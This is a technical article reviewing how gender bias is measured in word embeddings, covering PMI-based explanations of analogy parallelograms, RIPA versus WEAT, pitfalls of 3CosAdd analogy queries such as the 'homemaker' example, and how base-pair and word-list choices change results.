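| ***woman* − *man*** | **−1.39** | **1.39** | **−1.39** | **1.39** |
| *king* | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0.88 | −0.51 |
| *queen* | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.51 | 0.88 |
| ***queen* − *king*** | **−1.39** | **1.39** | **−1.39** | **1.39** |

The two differences are identical, so the four words form an exact parallelogram. Royalty cancels because it contributes the same amount to *woman* as to *man*, and the same amount to *queen* as to *king*. Every remaining number is plus or minus log(1.6/0.4), or 1.39. Without the logarithm, the differences would not match, since *woman* minus *man* would be (−1.8, 1.8, −0.6, 0.6) and *queen* minus *king* would be (−0.6, 0.6, −1.8, 1.8).

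A table built this way compresses well. These four words need only three numbers each: one constant, one for royalty and one for gender. If the vectors are too short, the weakest attributes are lost first. In the paper's example, royalty is the stronger attribute, so *king* and *queen* have identical vectors at two numbers and differ only when the third is added.

The parallelograms also remain when much of the table is noisy or missing, because an attribute affects every cell in a consistent pattern, while random errors in separate cells mostly cancel out. In one simulation, Korchinski and colleagues added noise and deleted about 85% of the words, which removed more than 97% of the cells. Vectors with at least as many numbers as there were attributes still completed analogies very accurately. Much longer vectors did worse in the noisy simulations because the extra numbers recorded noise.

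The same reasoning explains why *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman* still form a parallelogram after all the direct evidence linking male words to their female counterparts is removed, as Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos found in 2020. With eight attributes, the model has 256 words and 65,536 cells. Removing every pair of words that differ only in gender empties 256 cells, or 0.4% of the table. The information that *queen* is a female word comes from its co-occurrence with all the other words, and very little comes from sentences that also mention a king.

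Korchinski and colleagues checked these predictions against Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a standard set of 19,544 analogies. Vectors made from the logarithms completed more analogies than vectors made from the raw ratios. Accuracy levelled off as the vectors got longer, and it fell only slightly when they blanked out the word pairs that an analogy was about. They calculated the vectors directly from the counts instead of training word2vec. Most of the analogies concern grammar or geography, so the check supports the general mechanism more than any claim about gender.

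Real words are more complicated than those in the model. Korchinski and colleagues mention words with several meanings, such as *bank*, and attributes that form hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends this kind of theory to hierarchies by assuming that words co-occur less the further apart they are in a tree of concepts.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption for research on bias. It requires the contexts of *policewoman* and *policeman* to differ in the same way as those of *woman* and *man*, but real pairs often deviate from this pattern. *Nurse* also fits the model poorly. The word has no gender by definition but its contexts lean female, whereas the model's attributes are either on or off (an appendix adds a neutral value). The theory explains why a gender direction exists, but not how far along it *nurse* should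 be.

### Vector length and the Word Embedding Association Test

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, used the link with PMI to design a different score, the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a word *w* and a base pair *x* and *y*,

RIPA(*w*) = *w* · (*x* − *y*) / |*x* − *y*|

RIPA is the difference score multiplied by the length of *w*, with all three vectors kept at their trained lengths. With several base pairs, it uses the main direction that their difference vectors share.

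RIPA keeps the word vectors at their full length because scaling them would change their dot products, which would then no longer correspond to PMI. If the vectors reproduce PMI exactly and the neighbour vectors are multiples of the word vectors, RIPA equals log [*p*(*w*|*x*)/*p*(*w*|*y*)] times a number that depends only on the base pair. Ranking words by RIPA would then be the same as ranking them by this probability ratio in the text.

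Under the same assumptions, scaling can create an association that is not in the text. Suppose a word has a dot product of 1 with both *she* and *he*, so that it is equally frequent near each. If the vectors for the word and *she* have length 2 and the vector for *he* has length 2.5, the cosines are 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25 with *she* and 1/(2 × 2.5) = 0.20 with *he*, so the word appears closer to *she*. Ethayarajh and colleagues point to evidence that a vector's length depends on how common the word is, so this can happen whenever one base word is more frequent than the other.

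This criticism is aimed mainly at the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues modelled on the Implicit Association Test. WEAT takes two sets of target words, such as words for science and for the arts, and two sets of attribute words, such as male and female words. Each target word's score is its average cosine with one attribute set minus its average cosine with the other. The effect size is the difference between the two target sets' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores across all the target words.

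Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that WEAT overestimates bias because it uses cosines. They accept that the problem often goes unnoticed with gender, because pairs such as *man* and *woman* are about equally common in most text. It is more likely to matter for sets such as pleasant and unpleasant words, where the words in one set have no natural counterparts in the other.

"Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations" also shows that with one word in each target set, the WEAT effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the underlying difference. *Door* was rated more male than *curtain* when the attribute words were *masculine* and *feminine*, but more female when they were *woman* and *man*, with a p-value of 0 both times. Two target words can be arranged in only two ways, so the p-value must be 0 or 0.5. The example is a good warning about choosing attribute words, but a weak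 argument against WEAT as researchers normally use it, with longer lists that don't restrict the results in this way.

RIPA keeps the full vector length, but its score may still not match the ratio in the text, because word2vec's neighbour vectors are not multiples of its word vectors. Cosines remain a reasonable way to compare the directions of vectors, and calculating both scores is an easy way to find out whether a ranking depends on vector length.

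### Whether training exaggerates gender associations

Because RIPA has a predicted value for any set of counts, Ethayarajh and colleagues could compare the gender association in a text with the association in vectors trained on it. They trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and averaged the scores over ten base pairs. Negative scores are female:

| Word | Type | Predicted from the text | Measured in the vectors |
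|---|---|---|---|
| *queen* | gendered by definition | −0.365 | −0.826 |
| *king* | gendered by definition | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| *nurse* | stereotyped | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| *housekeeper* | stereotyped | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| *doctor* | stereotyped | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| *architect* | stereotyped | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| *ballpark* | neutral | 0.254 | 0.050 |
| *hormonal* | neutral | −0.326 | −0.551 |

Training did not make words more gendered in general. For 200 neutral words picked at random from the common vocabulary, the average size of the gender association was 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors. Individual words moved in both directions, as *ballpark* and *hormonal* show.

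Words that were already gendered did become more so. The average rose from 0.231 to 0.522 for 164 words that are gendered by definition, and from 0.253 to 0.450 for 68 stereotyped words. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to second-order association. *Nurse*, for example, moves closer to the female words than its direct co-occurrence with them would predict, because it shares many contexts with them. Some stereotyped words were exceptions, with *doctor* becoming less female and *architect* switching from one gender to the other.

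The predicted values depend on two constants that the researchers had to estimate. A wrong estimate would raise or lower the predictions for all three groups together, so it could not easily explain why only two of them changed. The choice of words is a more serious concern. The stereotyped words came from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had generated from the Google News vectors, so they were already known to be strongly gendered in at least one embedding. Some of the apparent exaggeration may come from this selection. A fairer test would choose the stereotyped words by asking people, before looking at any vectors.

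## Analogy queries, which add the difference to a third word

An analogy query has the form "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?", and the program looks for the word nearest to *b* − *a* + *c*. For "*man* is to *king* as *woman* is to what?", it looks for the word nearest to *king* − *man* + *woman*. The best-known biased example, "*man* is to *computer programmer* as *woman* is to *homemaker*", is in the title of a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

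Researchers still cite the analogy. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a paper on gender in BERT, gives it as an example of the stereotypes in word2vec vectors. But the query measures something different from what the analogy's wording suggests, and the software excludes the most likely answer.

### How the query produces *homemaker*

1. Scale every vector to length 1.
2. Calculate *computer programmer* − *man* + *woman*.
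3. Compute the cosine similarity between the result and every word.
4. Remove *computer programmer*, *man* and *woman* from the list.
5. Return the word with the highest remaining score.

This code runs the query with and without step 4, using the Google News vectors:

```python
import gensim.downloader as api

vectors = api.load("word2vec-google-news-300")

def unit(word):
    return vectors.get_vector(word, norm=True)

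# input words removed
print(vectors.most_similar(positive=["computer_programmer", "woman"],
                           negative=["man"], topn=5))

# input words kept
query = unit("computer_programmer") - unit("man") + unit("woman")
print(vectors.similar_by_vector(query, topn=5))
```

In *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) found that the query returned *homemaker* when the input words were excluded from the answers, as is usual, and *computer programmer* when they were allowed.

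The scoring rule in step 3 is 3CosAdd. The name comes from Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, who showed that it amounts to adding and subtracting three cosines. For a candidate word *x*, the rule gives the same order as

cos(*x*, *b*) + cos(*x*, *c*) − cos(*x*, *a*)

The last two terms are the difference score before division by the length of the difference vector. An analogy query therefore ranks words by this undivided score plus their similarity to the start word *b*, the word that the difference is added to.

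The table applies the formula to the invented vectors, for the query "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to what?"

| Word | Cosine with *doctor* | Cosine with *she* minus cosine with *he* | Sum | Cosine with *doctor* + *she* − *he* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *doctor* | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| *nurse* | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| *person* | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| *she* | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
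| *captain* | 0.86 | −0.27 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| *he* | 0.58 | −0.16 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

*Doctor* ranks first, and once the program removes it, the answer is *nurse*. This happens even though *doctor* has a difference score of 0, so the answer does not show that the vectors associate doctors with men. The start word's own gender association is not in the formula, so it cannot affect the order of the other words.

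The reversed query, "*She* is to *doctor* as *he* is to what?", returns *captain*, with a cosine of 0.98. *Doctor* looks like a man's job in the first query and a woman's job in the second, although its vector is the same in both.

### Multiplying the cosines

Because 3CosAdd is a sum, one large cosine can outweigh the other two. Levy and Goldberg give the example "*London* is to *England* as *Baghdad* is to what?" The answer should be *Iraq*, but their vectors gave *Mosul*, another Iraqi city. *Mosul* had a cosine of 0.755 with *Baghdad*, and *Iraq* had 0.631. *Iraq* scored higher when its cosine with *London* was subtracted from its cosine with *England*, but only by about 0.03.

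They proposed multiplying and dividing instead, a rule they named 3CosMul:

cos(*x*, *b*) × cos(*x*, *c*) / (cos(*x*, *a*) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. On Google's standard set of analogies, 3CosMul raised accuracy from 62.7% to 66.7%.

Cosines can be negative, which would make the product meaningless, so for word embeddings they first convert each cosine *y* to (*y* + 1)/2. This conversion can change the answer. With the invented vectors and unconverted cosines, *nurse* scores 1.05 and *doctor* scores 1.00, so *nurse* ranks first even when *doctor* is allowed as an answer. After the conversion, *doctor* again scores higher, by 1.00 to 0.96. In the Baghdad example, *Iraq* ranks first with the unconverted cosines that the paper uses to illustrate the rule, but *Mosul* ranks first after the conversion.

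Both rules are still in use. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) tests embeddings with 3CosAdd, 3CosMul and a third rule, 3CosAvg, which averages the results from several word pairs.

### The rule against returning input words

Step 4 is easy to miss because gensim does it silently. Simon (2021), in *How do I subtract and add vectors with gensim KeyedVectors?*, added and subtracted the vectors directly and was puzzled to get *king*, with a cosine of 0.80. Gordon Mohr replied that `most_similar` ignores every word named in the query, so it cannot return *king* here.

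The rule that the answer can't be one of the three query words suits the tests researchers first used, in which the four words are always different. It also suits analogies such as *he* is to *actor* as *she* is to *actress*. But English uses *doctor* for both men and women, so the natural answer to "*man* is to *doctor* as *woman* is to what?" is *doctor*, which the rule forbids.

Bolukbasi and colleagues mention the exclusion in an appendix and explain that without it, the start word is often the closest match. They add that with the exclusion, the answer is often a word very similar to the start word, and the method can then produce two opposite analogies, one with *x* as the male word and *y* as the female word, and the other with the roles reversed.

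The start word ranks first so often because its cosine with itself is 1. To outrank it, a candidate *x* must score higher on the gender part of the formula by more than 1 − cos(*x*, *b*). Zhang and colleagues report a cosine of 0.50 between *homemaker* and *computer programmer* in the Google News vectors, so *homemaker* would have to score more than 0.50 higher than *computer programmer* on the gender part. That is a larger gap than the 0.46 between *woman* and *man*.

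Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how often an analogy query returns one of its own input words. He trained word2vec on web pages and Wikipedia and ran Google's analogies, such as "*debug* is to *debugging* as *scream* is to what?", with the input words allowed as answers. The queries returned the third word, or start word (here *scream*), in 93% of cases and the second word (*debugging*) in 5%.

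With Nissim and colleagues' test on the Google News vectors, allowing the input words reduced the accuracy of 3CosAdd from 0.71 to 0.21 and that of 3CosMul from 0.73 to 0.45. They then ran three well-known gender queries:

| Query | Input words removed | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| *man* is to *doctor* as *woman* is to | *gynecologist* | *doctor* |
| *he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to | *nurse* | *doctor* |
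| *man* is to *computer programmer* as *woman* is to | *homemaker* | *computer programmer* |

3CosAdd and 3CosMul gave the same answers, and neither produced the popular version, in which *man* is to *doctor* as *woman* is to *nurse*. *Gynecologist* probably scores towards *woman* because the patients are women, so it is a poor example of a stereotype about doctors.

Nissim and colleagues conclude that it is unfair to call an embedding biased for not returning *doctor* when the software excludes that word. They are right, but returning *doctor* is not evidence of fairness either, because a program that allows the input words usually returns the start word whatever the query. For example, it often completes "*man* is to *king* as *woman* is to" with *king*.

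The usual query does contain some information about gender. After Bolukbasi and colleagues debiased the Google News vectors, "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to what?" returned *physician* instead of *nurse*. So in the original vectors, *nurse* was associated with *she* strongly enough to rank ahead of *physician*, a near-synonym of *doctor*. Comparing the difference scores of *nurse* and *physician* would show this more directly.

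### How much the subtraction contributes

Linzen also tested how many analogies a program can solve without using the difference vector properly. The baselines were simple:

- Return the nearest neighbour of the start word, ignoring the other two words.
- Add the second word to the start word without subtracting the first.
- Subtract the difference instead of adding it, which moves in the wrong direction.

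When the embeddings were trained with a window of five words on either side, 3CosAdd solved an average of 60% of the analogies across the 14 categories. Taking the nearest neighbour alone solved about 24%, and adding without subtracting solved about 31%. For plurals, such as *banana* and *bananas*, the nearest neighbour was right 70% of the time. Even moving in the wrong direction gave the correct plural in 45% of cases, because a noun and its plural are close together.

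Reversing the analogies lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points on average, although it should make no difference if the vectors represent a relation as a consistent direction. For well-known capitals, accuracy was 90% in one direction and 53% in the other. The categories where accuracy fell most also tended to be those where the nearest-neighbour baseline fell most, with a correlation of 0.72.

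Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, explained these results by splitting the 3CosAdd score into three parts. Let *s* be the start word, *x* the expected answer and *d* the difference vector. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score is

*s* · *x* + *d* · (*x* − *s*) + *d* · *s*

The first part of the score is the similarity between the start word and the answer. The second is larger when the step from the start word to the answer runs in the same direction as the difference vector, which is what an analogy test is supposed to measure. The third is the same for every candidate. For *doctor* and *nurse* in the invented example, the three parts are 0.67, 0.20 and 0, so about three-quarters of the score comes from similarity.

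Fournier and colleagues calculated the parts for real words using the Google News vectors and the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. The first part, similarity, was large throughout. The second was positive for every relation but almost always smaller.

They also found that the difference vectors were about as long as the word vectors themselves. This ruled out other researchers' suggestion that the start word came back so often because the difference vectors were too short to reach another word. The difference vectors did not point closely enough in the same direction, so adding one to a start word led away from every word in the vocabulary.

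### Whether *homemaker* reflects gender bias

Zhang and colleagues argue that *homemaker* is the answer because it resembles *computer programmer*, not because of gender bias. They reason that if *a* and *c* were identical, the sum *b* − *a* + *c* would equal *b*. The closer *a* and *c* are, the closer the sum is to *b*, and the more likely the answer is to be a word similar to *b*.

*Man* and *woman* are very close, with a cosine of 0.77. The cosine of 0.50 between *homemaker* and *computer programmer* is also high, since two random words average 0.13. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this 0.50 may be noise, because neither term is common and they see no obvious link between the meanings.

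They support the argument with queries unrelated to gender. For example, "*man* is to *apple* as *woman* is to what?" returns *apples*. They then took 550 word pairs from Google's analogies, leaving out the family words, and asked "*man* is to *x* as *woman* is to what?", with *x* as one word of each pair. The query returned the other word for 22% of the pairs, including 76% of the plural pairs. *Woman* minus *man* is not a plural direction, so these answers came from the similarity between the paired words.

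This is strong evidence that similarity matters, but gender may matter too. *Homemaker* had the highest score of any occupation on *she* minus *he*, at 0.36. If its score on *woman* minus *man* were about the same, the gender part of the formula would contribute 0.36 × 0.68, or about 0.24, and similarity would contribute 0.50. A word with no gender association would then need a cosine of at least 0.74 with *computer programmer* to score as high.

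Listing the nearest neighbours of *computer programmer*, without adding or subtracting anything, is a simple way to check whether the difference vector helped to put *homemaker* first in the analogy. It helped if *homemaker* is not at the top of that list. Either way, the analogy does not show whether the vectors associate *computer programmer* with men.

### Generating pairs of words

A researcher who asks about doctors or programmers has already chosen a word that is likely to give a striking answer. Bolukbasi and colleagues reduced this problem with a program that needs only *she* and *he* and finds both of the other words itself. It scores each pair of words *x* and *y* as follows:

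score(*x*, *y*) = cos(*she* − *he*, *x* − *y*) if |*x* − *y*| ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

The cosine is high when *x* differs from *y* in the same way as *she* differs from *he*. The limit δ keeps the two words reasonably similar. Bolukbasi and colleagues set it to 1, which means the cosine between *x* and *y* is at least 0.5 if their vectors have length 1.

The method works badly without a limit. Levy and Goldberg tested a rule that used only the direction, and it solved 14.5% of Google's analogies. They explain that for *man*, *woman* and *king*, such a rule tends to find female words that are not royal. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that *her* was the best female partner for the vast majority of words. They also looked for pairs whose difference vector was nearest to *she* − *he*, but many of these had no connection to gender, such as *seventh* and *sixth* or *tripled* and *doubled*.

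They showed 150 of the generated pairs to crowd workers. Ten workers judged each pair and answered two questions: whether it made sense as an analogy, and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. The paper reports that at least half the workers judged 72 pairs appropriate and 29 stereotyped. These are some of the ratings:

| *She* word | *He* word | Workers who called it appropriate | Workers who called it stereotyped |
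|---|---|---|---|
| *midwife* | *doctor* | 1 | 10 |
| *sewing* | *carpentry* | 2 | 9 |
| *nurse* | *surgeon* | 1 | 9 |
| *softball* | *baseball* | 4 | 8 |
| *hairdresser* | *barber* | 6 | 5 |
| *sister* | *brother* | 10 | 0 |
| *wonderful* | *great* | 0 | 1 |

The number of stereotyped pairs depends on how many workers must call a pair stereotyped for it to count. In the paper's full list of ratings, 29 pairs were called stereotyped by at least six workers, and 38 by at least five, the threshold described in the text. Roughly three in ten pairs were neither appropriate nor stereotyped by these standards.

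Zhang and colleagues object that this method also just returns similar words, because *she* and *he* are similar and the limit forces the other two words to be similar too. The limit is a maximum distance of 1, not a distance of exactly 1 as they describe it. The objection is also weaker here than for 3CosAdd, because the score of any pair within the limit depends only on the direction of the difference between its two words. The vocabulary contained about 348 million possible pairs, and most of the 150 that the workers saw were visibly about gender.

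The choice of limit and vocabulary is a more serious problem. Nissim and colleagues fixed *doctor* as the male word and looked for the best female partner under different limits and vocabularies. Bolukbasi and colleagues had used a limit of 1.0 and started from the 50,000 most frequent entries.

| Limit δ | Top 10,000 entries | Top 50,000 entries | Top 100,000 entries | Top 500,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
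| 0.8 | *doctors* | *doctors* | *gynecologist* | *gynecologist* |
| 0.9 | *nurse* | *nurse* | *gynecologist* | *gynecologist* |
| 1.0 | *nurse* | *midwife* | *gynecologist* | *gynecologist* |
| 1.1 | *nurse* | *midwife* | *gynecologist* | *nurse midwife* |
| 1.2 | *woman* | *woman* | *gynecologist* | *nurse midwife* |

A limit of 0.8 requires a cosine of at least 0.68 with *doctor*, which leaves *doctors* as the best answer in the smaller vocabularies. At 1.2 the required cosine is 0.28, so *woman* qualifies. *Gynecologist* is the 51,839th most frequent entry, just outside the vocabulary that Bolukbasi and colleagues used. Nobody has a set of correct answers for choosing the limit, so a researcher can get *doctors*, *nurse*, *midwife* or *gynecologist* from the same vectors without making a mistake.

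The same cut-off excluded *computer programmer*, which ranks 57,255th, so the pair generator could not have produced the example in the paper's title. Nissim and colleagues confirm that the example came from 3CosAdd.

Nissim and colleagues also warn about selective reporting. Most people ask "*man* is to *doctor* as *woman* is to what?", and few swap *man* and *woman*. Some then skip the first answer and report a more offensive one from further down the list, as happened with some published racial analogies. The researchers recommend reporting all the top answers, including those that look harmless.

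### Regularities that remain with a better test

Differences between word vectors may still be meaningful. In the theory of Korchinski and colleagues, four words such as *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen* form an exact parallelogram, so the right answer would rank first even if the input words were allowed as answers. Real vectors fit this pattern less closely, but they may still be far from random.

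Fournier and colleagues designed a test that leaves out the similarity between the start word and the answer. It compares the difference vectors directly:

1. Take the true pairs for a relation, such as *France* and *Paris*, or *China* and *Beijing*.
2. Compute the difference vector for each pair, and the cosine between every two difference vectors.
3. Shuffle the second words to make false pairs, such as *France* and *Beijing*, and compute the same cosines.
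4. Find the probability that a cosine from the true pairs is higher than one from the false pairs.

The result is called the pairing consistency score. It is 0.5 if the true pairs are no more parallel than the shuffled ones, and 1 if they are always more parallel. Comparing against shuffled pairs is necessary because countries are in one region of the embedding and capitals in another, so even *France* minus *Beijing* and *China* minus *Paris* would point in roughly the same direction.

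These are the results for the Google News vectors:

| Type of relation | Usual accuracy | Accuracy with input words allowed | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections, such as plurals | 0.686 | 0.099 | 0.851 |
| Words formed from other words | 0.158 | 0.005 | 0.679 |
| Facts, such as capitals | 0.198 | 0.203 | 0.559 |
| Word meanings, such as synonyms | 0.063 | 0.006 | 0.539 |

Every type scored above 0.5, while all the artificial sets of pairs scored almost exactly 0.5. Fournier and colleagues conclude that the embeddings do represent relations as directions, and that the usual analogy test is a bad way to detect them. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) repeats both conclusions.

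However, the regularities are much stronger for grammar than for meaning. Scores of 0.559 and 0.539 are only slightly better than chance, and a stereotype about occupations has more in common with relations of meaning than with plurals. The averages also combine gender with other relations. These results are a good reason to take difference vectors seriously, but they give little support to any particular biased analogy.

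Nissim and colleagues write that embeddings encode human biases and that the problem deserves the field's full attention. They object to using analogies as evidence, because analogies can exaggerate some biases and hide others. The 2016 finding of bias does not depend on the *homemaker* analogy, since Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked occupations and compared the ranking with people's judgements.

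### What an analogy adds to a ranking

Unlike a plain ranking, an analogy query also includes similarity to the start word, which helps a researcher find words that are related to *doctor* and associated with *she*. A plain ranking of the whole vocabulary would put pronouns and words such as *actress* near the top, and a researcher would have to search for the medical words.

The drawback of an analogy query is that it combines similarity and gender into one number and shows only the top-ranked word. Listing the 50 nearest neighbours of *doctor* and sorting them by difference score is a clearer way to answer the same question. The list shows the similarity and difference score of every word, can include *doctor* itself, and requires no distance limit. The difference score of *computer programmer* is enough to show whether the vectors associate that term with men.

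Generated pairs can still be a good source of words to investigate. *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (2025) takes its test words from the pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues published and looks for gender bias in their translations. This avoids most of the problems with analogies because the evidence comes from the translations rather than from the pairs.

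## Choosing the word pair and the words to be ranked

Ranking words by difference score avoids the main problems of analogy queries, but the researcher still has to choose a base pair and a set of words to rank. Both choices can change the result. Zhang and colleagues found that in the Google News vectors, *professor* can fall on either the female or the male side, depending on the base pair.

### What else differs within a pair

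Subtracting one base word's vector from the other's cancels what the words share and leaves every difference between them, not only gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose *she* and *he* because both words are frequent and have few other meanings. *Man* is less suitable because it can also refer to people in general or be used as a verb (*man the station*) or an exclamation (*oh man!*). *Woman* has no matching uses, so the effect of these uses of *man* stays in the difference vector.

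Most other pairs have a similar flaw. *Her* is both an object (*they saw her*) and a possessive (*her book*), while the male equivalents are two separate words, *him* and *his*. *Mother* and *father* bring in family roles, and a *father* can also be a priest. *Gal* and *guy* are casual, and *Mary* and *John* are not opposites the way *she* and *he* are. Even *grandmother* and *grandfather* differ, because *grandfather* is also a verb, as when lawmakers *grandfather* an old exemption into a new rule.

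The table compares ten pairs on four sets of words. The first two columns come from Bolukbasi and colleagues and show how often words suggested by crowd workers fell on the expected side of each pair. The other two come from Zhang and colleagues and give Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Base pair | Gendered by definition | Stereotyped | Bem traits (kappa) | Animal names (kappa) |
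|---|---|---|---|---|
| *she*–*he* | 92% | 89% | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| *her*–*his* | 84% | 87% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| *woman*–*man* | 90% | 83% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| *Mary*–*John* | 75% | 87% | −0.03 | 0.54 |
| *herself*–*himself* | 93% | 89% | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| *daughter*–*son* | 93% | 91% | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| *mother*–*father* | 91% | 85% | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| *gal*–*guy* | 85% | 85% | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| *girl*–*boy* | 90% | 86% | −0.08 | 0.54 |
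| *female*–*male* | 84% | 75% | 0.01 | 0.08 |

All ten pairs do well on the crowd workers' words, which are easy cases. The 26 animal names come in 13 pairs, such as *hen* and *rooster*. *She*–*he* classified 20 of the names correctly (a kappa of 0.54), while *female*–*male* classified 14 correctly, about as many as expected from guessing. Some of the errors are understandable, since writers use *lion* for both sexes.

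The Bem traits come from a 1974 inventory by the psychologist Sandra Bem, who listed traits that people considered desirable in men, such as *assertive*, or in women, such as *compassionate*. Zhang and colleagues tested 58 words from the inventory, including related forms such as *assertiveness*. The average kappa was only 0.17, which corresponds to roughly six correct answers in ten. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writers may seldom use these words near *he* and *she*. Alternatively, stereotypes from 1974 may be a poor guide to later news articles. The test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

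### How often the pairs disagree

Zhang and colleagues also scored 320 occupations with each of the ten pairs, using the plain difference between the two cosines. They used each pair to label every occupation female or male, and found a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.45 across the ten pairs. If the labels are split evenly, two pairs agree on about 72% of occupations. Only about a quarter of the occupations got the same label from all ten pairs.

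The sizes of the scores also depended on the word pair. On average, 69% of switches from one pair to another changed an occupation's score by at least one standard deviation (0.053).

The angles between the difference vectors account for much of the disagreement about direction. The ten pairs' difference vectors have an average cosine of 0.5 with each other, compared with 0.00 for random words. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, so they put a word whose vector points in a random direction on opposite sides with a probability of 60/180, or one in three. That would give a kappa of 0.33, and the observed 0.45 is only modestly higher.

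Counting sign changes makes the method look worse than it is, because most occupations score close to zero, where signs change easily. The 69% figure is harder to dismiss. Leaving out the division by |*a* − *b*| could account for some of it, but the figure was still 66% for RIPA, the score Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed, which includes this division.

The choice of word pair affects the results more than the choice of formula. With the same base pair, RIPA and the difference of cosines agreed on the direction of bias with an average kappa of 0.83. Replacing *man* and *woman* with *king* and *queen* reversed the direction of the measured bias for 91 of the 320 occupations under RIPA.

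### Combining several pairs

Using several word pairs reduces the influence of any one word's odd meanings. The simplest method is to average the pairs' difference vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They subtracted each pair's midpoint from both of its word vectors, pooled the results from all ten pairs, and used the direction of greatest variation as the gender direction.

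This direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten difference vectors. If the cosine between any two of them were exactly 0.5, it would account for 55% of the variation, and each of the other nine components for 5%. It would also be identical to the average and have a cosine of 0.74 with every pair, so it would be closer to each pair than the pairs are to each other.

The two methods can give different answers when the words are not well matched. Suppose that *woman* − *man* and *mother* − *father* both equal *g*, for gender, and that *mother* − *woman* and *father* − *man* both equal *p*, for parenthood. Swapping the male words gives

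*woman* − *father* = *g* − *p*
*mother* − *man* = *g* + *p*

The average is still *g*, because it depends only on which words are female and which are male. Principal component analysis finds the line along which the vectors extend furthest, in either direction. If *g* and *p* are at right angles and *p* is longer, it returns the parenthood direction instead of the gender direction.

Antoniak and Mimno (2021) found a similar effect in *Bad Seeds* when they shuffled the ten pairs, using vectors trained on 8,888 *New York Times* articles from 2016. With the original pairs, *herself*, *ms*, *her*, *she* and *pregnant* were at one end of the ranking, and *his*, *himself* and three baseball words were at the other. After shuffling, *son*, *father*, *mother* and *aunt* were all at the same end.

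A simple average is safer for lists that have no natural pairs, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. With principal component analysis, the researcher also has to check which end of the resulting direction is female, because the component's sign is arbitrary.

### Where researchers get their word lists

Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers took words from the text under study, and seven reused lists from earlier papers. Six borrowed from psychology and other social sciences, and five chose words by hand. Dictionaries and similar resources, crowd workers and population statistics were less common sources. Some papers used more than one source, and some did not explain their choice.

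Several lists contained the association they were supposed to measure. A list for domestic work included *mom* and *mum*, so almost any text would associate domestic work with women. A list of words for women consisted of occupations and roles such as *nanny*, *librarians* and *socialite*. A list of unpleasant words included *cancer*, *jail* and *poverty*, which may occur more often in writing about some groups for reasons other than prejudice.

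Antoniak and Mimno tested whether the choice of word list matters by comparing reader reviews of romance novels with reviews of history and biography. They took six published lists of words for women and measured how close each list was to unpleasant words in each set of reviews. With some lists, the two sets did not clearly differ, while with others the difference was much larger. A researcher could therefore reach different conclusions about the same reviews depending on which paper's list they copied.

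Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the study. The original code was not public, so they wrote their own, but could not reproduce the original vocabulary sizes. They still found large differences between lists for women, and the shuffled pairs again gave a confused ranking, with *she* and *his* at the same end. Both teams worked mainly with small bodies of text, but Antoniak and Mimno found similar variation between lists in vectors trained on the much larger Google News corpus.

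### Which words to rank

A fixed list, such as 320 occupations, lets researchers compare embeddings with each other and with employment figures. But a list can fail if the embedding lacks many of its words. Chaloner and Maldonado (2019), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, tested vectors with a vocabulary of only 7,400 words. They found no bias when they compared words for intelligence with words for appearance, but the vocabulary contained only 4 of the 25 intelligence words and 7 of the 25 appearance words.

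Ranking the whole vocabulary can turn up words that nobody thought to test, but pronouns and family words fill both ends of the ranking. Many researchers therefore remove words that are gendered by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick out 218 such words, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the 3 million entries in the Google News file. They call the choice of words partly subjective. *Beard* and *rabbi* are borderline, for example, because some women have beards and some Jewish congregations have female rabbis. Labelling gendered words in the ranking is better than deleting them, because readers can disagree with the labels and can use words such as *herself* to check that the direction is right.

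Rare words have unreliable vectors, so researchers usually set a minimum frequency. Antoniak and Mimno dropped words that occurred fewer than 10 times in their texts, and raised the threshold to 100 when they ranked *New York Times* words. A higher threshold reduces noise but also removes uncommon occupations, just as the limit of 50,000 entries excluded *computer programmer*.

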